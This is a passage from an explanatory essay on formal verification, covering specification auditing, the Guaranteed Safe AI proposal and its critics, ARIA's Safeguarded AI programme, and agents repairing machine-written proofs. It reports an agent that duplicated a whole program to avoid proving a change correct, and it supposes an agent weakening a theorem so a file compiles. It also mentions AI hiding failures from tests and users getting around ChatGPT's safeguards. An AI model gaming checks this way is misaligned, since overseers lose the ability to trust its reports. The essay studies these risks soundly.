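The second candidate formula requires the robot to be at home at some point after reaching the flag. A robot that starts at home and then stays at the flag therefore satisfies the first candidate but not the second. A program can find this behaviour, show it to a person and ask whether it should count as a win. If the person answers "no", the program can eliminate the first candidate without the person having to read a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method along these lines, in which people only label behaviours and answer questions in ordinary language.

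STL Debugger works in the other direction, generating behaviours that illustrate what a user's formula means. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used it to formalise dangerous driving situations from an international standard. The paper reported that the tool helped even people trained in logic, but did not measure how many errors it caught.

For software, ordinary test cases can reveal a weak specification. Suppose the specification of a function `max` requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. A programmer adds the test that `max([1, 3, 2])` equals 3. Dafny checks the test using only the specification, which also allows 4, so it can't prove that the result is 3. The failure shows that the specification should also require the result to be in the list. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations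 Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such tests are effective at finding incomplete specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) is about certifying the strength of Dafny specifications more directly.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used language models to translate 150 traffic rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. Disagreement shows that at least one step went wrong, and the system tries to repair that step. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the first translation misread the rule and the later ones were accurate, both formal versions would contain the same mistake. A person could still catch it by comparing the English translation with the original rule.

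Dalal benefited similarly from a simple display Claude built, which showed the Lean code beside the theorems in English. Most of the errors in the definitions were found only after the display was built.

A specification can also be right about a model that doesn't match the program. Tolmach and Klaus recommend testing the model against the real program, as the CPython projects did. It is much harder to test a model against a road, a power grid or a human body.

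### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed to extend verification from train brakes to advanced AI acting in the world. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
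- A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model. This can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For the car, these would be the equations of motion, x ≤ m and KeYmaera X. As with the monitors in the section on learned components, nobody has to understand the AI itself, because the verifier can check its outputs.

The main argument for the proposal is that testing can't rule out rare failures or failures that an AI hides because it recognises the test. ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

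Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low, cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models derived from the laws of physics rank higher still. They rank specifications similarly, from the intuitions of human judges up to a complete formal account of everything people want. The proposal doesn't need the highest level of either. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that modeling something like an economy would require help from AI.

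They anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave several answers. A world model can include uncertainty about itself. Any other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. If an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, it should be possible to build a model accurate enough to predict what its plans would do.

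The last answer seems weak, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson made one of the most detailed cases against the proposal, and Nora Ammann answered it point by point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's central objection is that a proof can only be about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander to prove that the program was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover whether the lander would reach the ground intact.

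Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model only has to include everything that could really happen, and can also include things that couldn't. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. For example, a model that allows any temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Quesel and colleagues used a sound overapproximation for the car when they assumed only that its braking rate lies between two limits.

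The disagreement is over whether such a model can be cautious enough to be true and still allow the system to do anything useful. Suppose pedestrians can run in any direction at up to 3 m/s. Someone standing 2 m from the car's path could be in front of it within two thirds of a second. In that time, a car braking at 5 m/s² loses 3.3 m/s, so it can be sure of stopping only if it passes that person at no more than about 12 km/h. Drivers go faster because they assume that pedestrians won't suddenly run into the road. A model with that assumption would permit normal driving, but it would sometimes be wrong.

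One commenter on Ammann's reply called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. Another asked how anybody would produce one of human psychology, which Ammann expects some of the AI systems in question to be able to exploit. Ammann responds to this kind of problem largely by limiting the scope of guaranteed safe AI. Ammann describes it as unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and as meant for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

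Dickson also objects that engineers can estimate failure rates but can't guarantee a rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the proposal never required zero, since the specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't remove the gap between the model and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for that gap. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

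(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. With ε = 0.1%, that is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. No proof supplies ε. People have to estimate it from observations, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the kind of evidence that the proof was supposed to improve on.

Ammann suggests verifying a system for short periods and switching to a simple backup controller if observations stop matching the model. A critic in the comments liked the monitoring but thought it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the theorem about the car assumes the model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether that assumption still holds.

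The two sides disagree most about biology. Dickson argues that nobody should expect DNA synthesis machines to be provably safe, because predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a human body. Ammann replies that a cautious check could be much simpler. It would compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The check would also block some useful gene therapies.

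The check avoids simulating a body, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The specification would also allow a virus that destroys crops, because such a virus never enters a human cell.

Finally, a proof about a machine is useful only if it matches the machine actually in use. Dickson points out that somebody could have altered the circuits or built them badly. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Signatures can detect changes to a file but not manufacturing defects.

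Despite these disagreements, both sides see value in verified software. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to produce it, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann thinks securing critical software is worthwhile even if verification never extends to physical systems.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up. The original plan was to show that a "gatekeeper" could make advanced AI safe to use in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind one.

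ARIA has since changed its plans twice. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why ARIA had cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who has now taken over as director, sets out a new plan from May 2026. It moves the £18 million for training specialised AI into software tools for modelling and proof. It also drops the goal of early international agreement about gatekeepers, which Ammann considers less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient.

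The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. ARIA attributes this focus to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to the critics' objections. Still, the new plan starts where the critics have the fewest objections, because a firewall's environment is mostly digital and its specification is relatively easy to write. The programme, due to end in late 2027, still includes physical systems, but a demonstration on a firewall would be little evidence that the approach works for a power grid.

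Ammann's plan also acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so one part of the programme funds tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The capture-the-flag experiment suggests testing these tools by giving people specifications that are known to be wrong and counting how many they reject.

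## Rebuilding, repairing and certifying machine-written proofs

A sound checker and a careful audit of the specification can establish that one version of a system is safe in the model, but the proof may stop compiling when the system or the proof assistant changes. In August 2026, Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of about 13 million lines, and 5,672 of its files needed individual repair after one upgrade of Lean. Agents can now do much of this repair work. Changes that make an old assumption false are the difficult ones, because a repaired proof can compile with that assumption still in it.

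### Why a harmless change can break a proof

This small Lean program comes with a proof that its result is always less than 10:

```
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

theorem small (n : Nat) : lastDigit n < 10 := by
  unfold lastDigit
  omega
```

The tactic `unfold` replaces `lastDigit n` with its definition, leaving the goal n % 10 < 10, where n % 10 is the remainder after dividing n by 10. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, proves that. Now suppose a programmer moves the calculation into a helper function:

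```
def helper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := helper n
```

The program gives the same results and the theorem is still true, but the proof fails. After `unfold`, the goal is `helper n < 10`, and `omega` has no information about `helper`. Changing the first tactic to `unfold lastDigit helper` fixes the proof.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested how often this happens. They made 458 small changes to short Lean programs, had Lean prove that each change preserved the program's behaviour, and reran the old proofs unaltered. When the change moved code into a helper function, only about 4% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13–27% of those from three specialised language models. The human proofs were written as quality checks for a benchmark and not designed to last, so this doesn't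 show that machine proofs are sturdier than good human ones.

Most breakages were trivial. Adding the helper's name to one line repaired 109 of the 139 broken proofs that had a suitable line to edit. But the programs were short, and Mandiga and Li did not test larger changes, such as a new algorithm or a different way of storing data.

They also found that different valid proofs by the same model often broke under different changes. A project could therefore ask for several proofs and keep the one that survives the most likely changes, though they did not try this.

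### Upkeep in long-lived projects

The seL4 team worked on its original proof from 2005 to 2009 and has maintained it ever since. In slides from 2016, Klein and colleagues quote a team member's conclusion: "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever." According to Donaldson, when the team added reply capabilities, which are permissions to answer a message, updating the proofs took around a person-year. The original kernel proof had taken about 11 person-years.

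*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) puts the seL4 proofs at well over a million lines, up from about 200,000 in 2009. The paper aims to show that programs on seL4 can't leak secrets through how long operations take. Doing so risked turning many parts of the specification that only read data into parts that also change it, which could have broken proofs throughout the project. The researchers therefore developed the new reasoning in a separate model and tried to disturb the existing proofs as little as possible. The effort of maintaining proofs thus affects which guarantees people attempt, as well as how much work they put into the ones they have.

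Some teams stop updating the code they are verifying to match the production code. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that the Verisoft XT project at first applied every production code change to the version it was verifying, but this took so much time from the verification that the team later froze its copy. A proof about a frozen copy guarantees nothing about the current product until somebody updates the copy and the proof.

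Modular design can reduce the proof repair needed after a code change. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 from small modules with narrow interfaces, which should allow each module to be verified separately. A change inside one module would then not affect the other modules' proofs, as long as the interface stayed the same.

### Repair tools before language models

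Researchers have worked on automating this upkeep for years. The survey by Ringer and colleagues describes refactoring tools, which apply a change, such as a new name or a reorganised file, throughout a development. One of them, POLAR, guarantees that every lemma that passed before the refactoring still passes afterwards.

Repair tools handle changes in what the definitions and lemmas mean. Ringer's PUMPKIN PATCH learns a repair from an example. Suppose a library lemma used to conclude n ≤ m + 1 and now concludes n ≤ m. The new conclusion is stronger, but proofs that relied on the old one can still break. If a person repairs one of them by adding a step from n ≤ m to n ≤ m + 1, the tool can extract that step and reuse it in the others.

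A later tool, PUMPKIN Pi, repairs proofs after a data type is replaced with an equivalent one. For example, a project might switch from storing the number 3 as S (S (S 0)) to storing it in binary. Each form converts to the other without losing information, so the tool can use the conversions to turn proofs about the old form into proofs about the new one.

These methods are predictable, but they work only when the change has the right structure. Xu and Odersky (2026) note in *Agentic Proof Automation* that such tools can't handle arbitrary changes or explain in ordinary language why a repair failed.

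### What agents do now

Xu and Odersky used general code agents to build a 14,000-line Lean proof about a programming language. The agents completed 43 of 48 repairs and 28 of 35 refactorings. Repairs took an average of 4.9 runs of Lean, compared with 8.3 for new proofs, probably because the broken proof still showed the intended approach.

In one case, an agent repaired proofs after the researchers added data that programs can modify. It fixed ten problems in a file in 14 minutes, then reported that one theorem could no longer be proved. The theorem was that a step of a program still works when everything the program has no permission to use is hidden. But the new rules let a program read modifiable data without permission. The researchers agreed that the rules were wrong and had the agent change them. If the agent had instead weakened the theorem to make the file compile, it could have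 hidden this mistake in the design.

The best record of routine upkeep comes from *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), in which agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The proofs are about the compiled program, so almost any change to the source moves addresses and breaks some of the proofs. The project adopted 26 new versions of the source. The 25 updates with usable timing records took 39.5 hours of agent time in total, less than 2% of the agent time spent on the whole project.

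One update accounted for nearly a third of those hours. The programmers had added a check to the C code, so the specification had to change as well as the addresses.

### When an invariant becomes false

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a more fundamental change. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer use. It groups objects by age and usually examines only the young ones. The original proof relied on the invariant that no old object points to a younger one, which was true because programs could not modify objects after creating them.

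The new version allows modification, so a program can make an old object point to a young one. If nothing else points to the young object, a collector that examines only young objects would free it while the program still needs it. The new collector therefore records such pointers and treats their targets as in use. OpenAI's agent Codex proposed the invariant that every old-to-young pointer is recorded, and Wang judged it to be the right one. PUMPKIN Pi could not have made this repair because the old and new conditions are not equivalent.

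Rocq accepted the main theorem on April 29. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still required that no old object point to a younger one. The theorem was fine, but the guarantee for the actual program would have excluded the case the new version was meant to handle. The condition was left over from the original human proof and was not an error Rocq could detect.

| Change | Agent time | Human prompts |
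|---|---|---|
| Typical xv6 update (median) | 35 minutes | 2 |
| Costliest xv6 update | 12.2 hours | Not given |
| New invariant for CertiGC | 59.3 hours | 415 |

Wang's figures cover the last 12 days of a project that people had already worked on for more than a year. Of the prompts, 81 came in the final three days, during the audit and clean-up. The prompt count understates the human work because it leaves out the time Wang spent thinking about each prompt.

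### Thirteen million lines

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in 129 pages. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens (the pieces of text a language model produces). Anthropic gives no price, but at an illustrative $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $150,000, or about $5 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof.

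People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested priorities. Lean's kernel and a second checker both accepted the result. Since the final statement uses only ordinary definitions from Lean's mathematics library, a mistake in one of Claude's own definitions could not weaken it. An operating system kernel like seL4 has no such short statement of correctness, so its readers have much more to check.

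Even compiling the proof was difficult. Kevin Buzzard writes in the Xena post that he downloaded it at Anthropic's request and quickly ran out of memory. He would not make any claims about the proof until it compiled, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine of that size, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

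That document includes Claude's own assessment of the proof, which is fairly critical:

- About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.
- Nearly a third of the text consists of generated settings that keep each proof's surroundings fixed.
- The files have no comments, because the agents' notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping and the team removed them.
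- Upgrading from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

At ten minutes each, those 5,672 repairs would take a person about 945 hours, or half a working year. Skipping upgrades isn't a good solution either, because anyone who stays on Lean 4.30 keeps the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof, which version 4.32.2 fixed. Running the finished proof through an up-to-date independent checker might avoid some of the repairs, but it wouldn't help someone who needs to change the theorem.

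### What people lose when nobody understands the proof

A proof can explain why a system is safe as well as establish that it is. From the car's invariant, v² ≤ 2b(m − x), an engineer can see that the car is safe because it can always stop, and that halving the braking rate doubles the stopping distance. A machine could prove the car safe for b = 5 by splitting the possible speeds and distances into thousands of cases. The kernel would accept that proof, but an engineer couldn't use it to work out whether the car would still be safe with weaker brakes.

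Machine-written proofs can also be hard to reuse. Buzzard takes the Fermat proof as evidence that AI-written proofs are "now robust enough to be built upon", since its later parts rest on many earlier ones. But Anthropic published Claude's warning that the major theorems along the way are proved only in the restricted forms this proof needs. Someone with a different problem may have to prove the general versions from scratch.

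The most serious loss for safety work may be the ability to diagnose problems in a proof. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) describes having an agent write a small verified SAT solver in Rocq, including a proof file of over 7,000 lines. Spiwack is an expert in such proofs but soon lost track of this one. When the agent took a long time, Spiwack couldn't tell whether it was lost or the proof was badly organised, and so couldn't help. People who work on a badly designed proof by hand notice how painful it is and fix the design, but Spiwack didn't have that signal.

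Agents can recover some of this understanding. When Spiwack's agent decided that something could not be proved, it usually produced a good counterexample. An engineer could also delete an assumption and ask an agent to prove the theorem again. Success would show that the assumption is unnecessary, but failure could mean either that the theorem needs it or that the agent didn't find the proof.

Other agents tidy up finished proofs. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak, 2026) shortens Lean proofs and makes them faster to check, keeping a change only if Lean accepts it on every required version. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) presents a system that can extract pieces of a generated proof into separate theorems. This should reduce duplication, but a short proof can still be hard to understand.

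### Writing the proof again

One answer to these worries is that nobody needs to understand or maintain a proof if an agent can write a new one whenever the system changes. The xv6 record supports this for routine changes, and there is also evidence from larger migrations. Theorem estimates that its 1,276 verified translations from Rocq to Lean would have taken people 2.75 person-years. Spiwack cites the port of a verified garbage collector between versions of F\*, which was still laborious with agents' help but much less so than a manual port. The Microsoft Research report *Proofs Promptly* also includes such work.

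Regenerating proofs is expensive. Spiwack usually used a week's allowance of tokens in under two days, and guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the code. A cheaper model gave disastrous results. The agent once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a change was correct. Because somebody has to check for such workarounds after every regeneration, Spiwack recommends keeping the statements that matter separate from the proofs, which makes changes to those statements easier to notice.

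*Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, by the developers of the proof language F\*, also warns that agents can produce far more than people can review. The developers' agents have written more than 100,000 lines each for a garbage collector and a secure network protocol. The paper advises people to design the abstractions so that they can understand the results.

Regenerating a proof works best when the theorem stays the same and remains true. In the CertiGC project, an agent told only to make the old specification pass might have kept the false assumption. A project can discard its proof scripts fairly safely if people still understand the specification, the main invariants and the reasons for each assumption, all of which are much shorter than the proof.

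### What certifiers ask for

Developers of civil aircraft software usually follow the DO-178C standard. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets them use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. To do so, they must show that the formal notation has a precise meaning, that the analysis method is sound, and that every assumption is justified. They still have to run some tests on the real hardware.

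For the car, the assumptions include a braking rate of b and a new decision at least every ε seconds. A certifier applying the same rules would want evidence for both, such as brake tests on wet roads, which a better prover can't supply, and an analysis of the computer's timing.

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its job. DO-178C requires it when a tool replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the tool's output. If a language model writes a proof and a kernel checks it, the model should not need qualification, but the kernel does. The kernel can miss an error but can't introduce one into the aircraft's software, so it normally falls under one of the two least demanding of the five qualification levels. If a language model also reviews the specification in place of a person, its judgment becomes part of the evidence, and qualifying the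 model would be very hard.

Aviation has already relied on proofs that nobody reads. Airbus replaced some tests of the A380's software with results from a tool based on an automated prover. But engineers had written the properties the tool checked, one function at a time, and understood the code.

Qualification also makes upgrades harder, because a new version of the checker may need to be qualified again. A manufacturer that keeps an aircraft in service for decades would have to weigh the effort of requalifying the checker against the risk of missing a fix for a soundness bug.

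It is not clear whether any aviation authority has issued guidance on proofs written by language models. DO-333 is too old to cover them, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning mainly covers learned components in aviation systems. Without specific guidance, a developer would have to argue from the existing rules. That argument is much easier to make if the model wrote only the proof and people can justify everything else.
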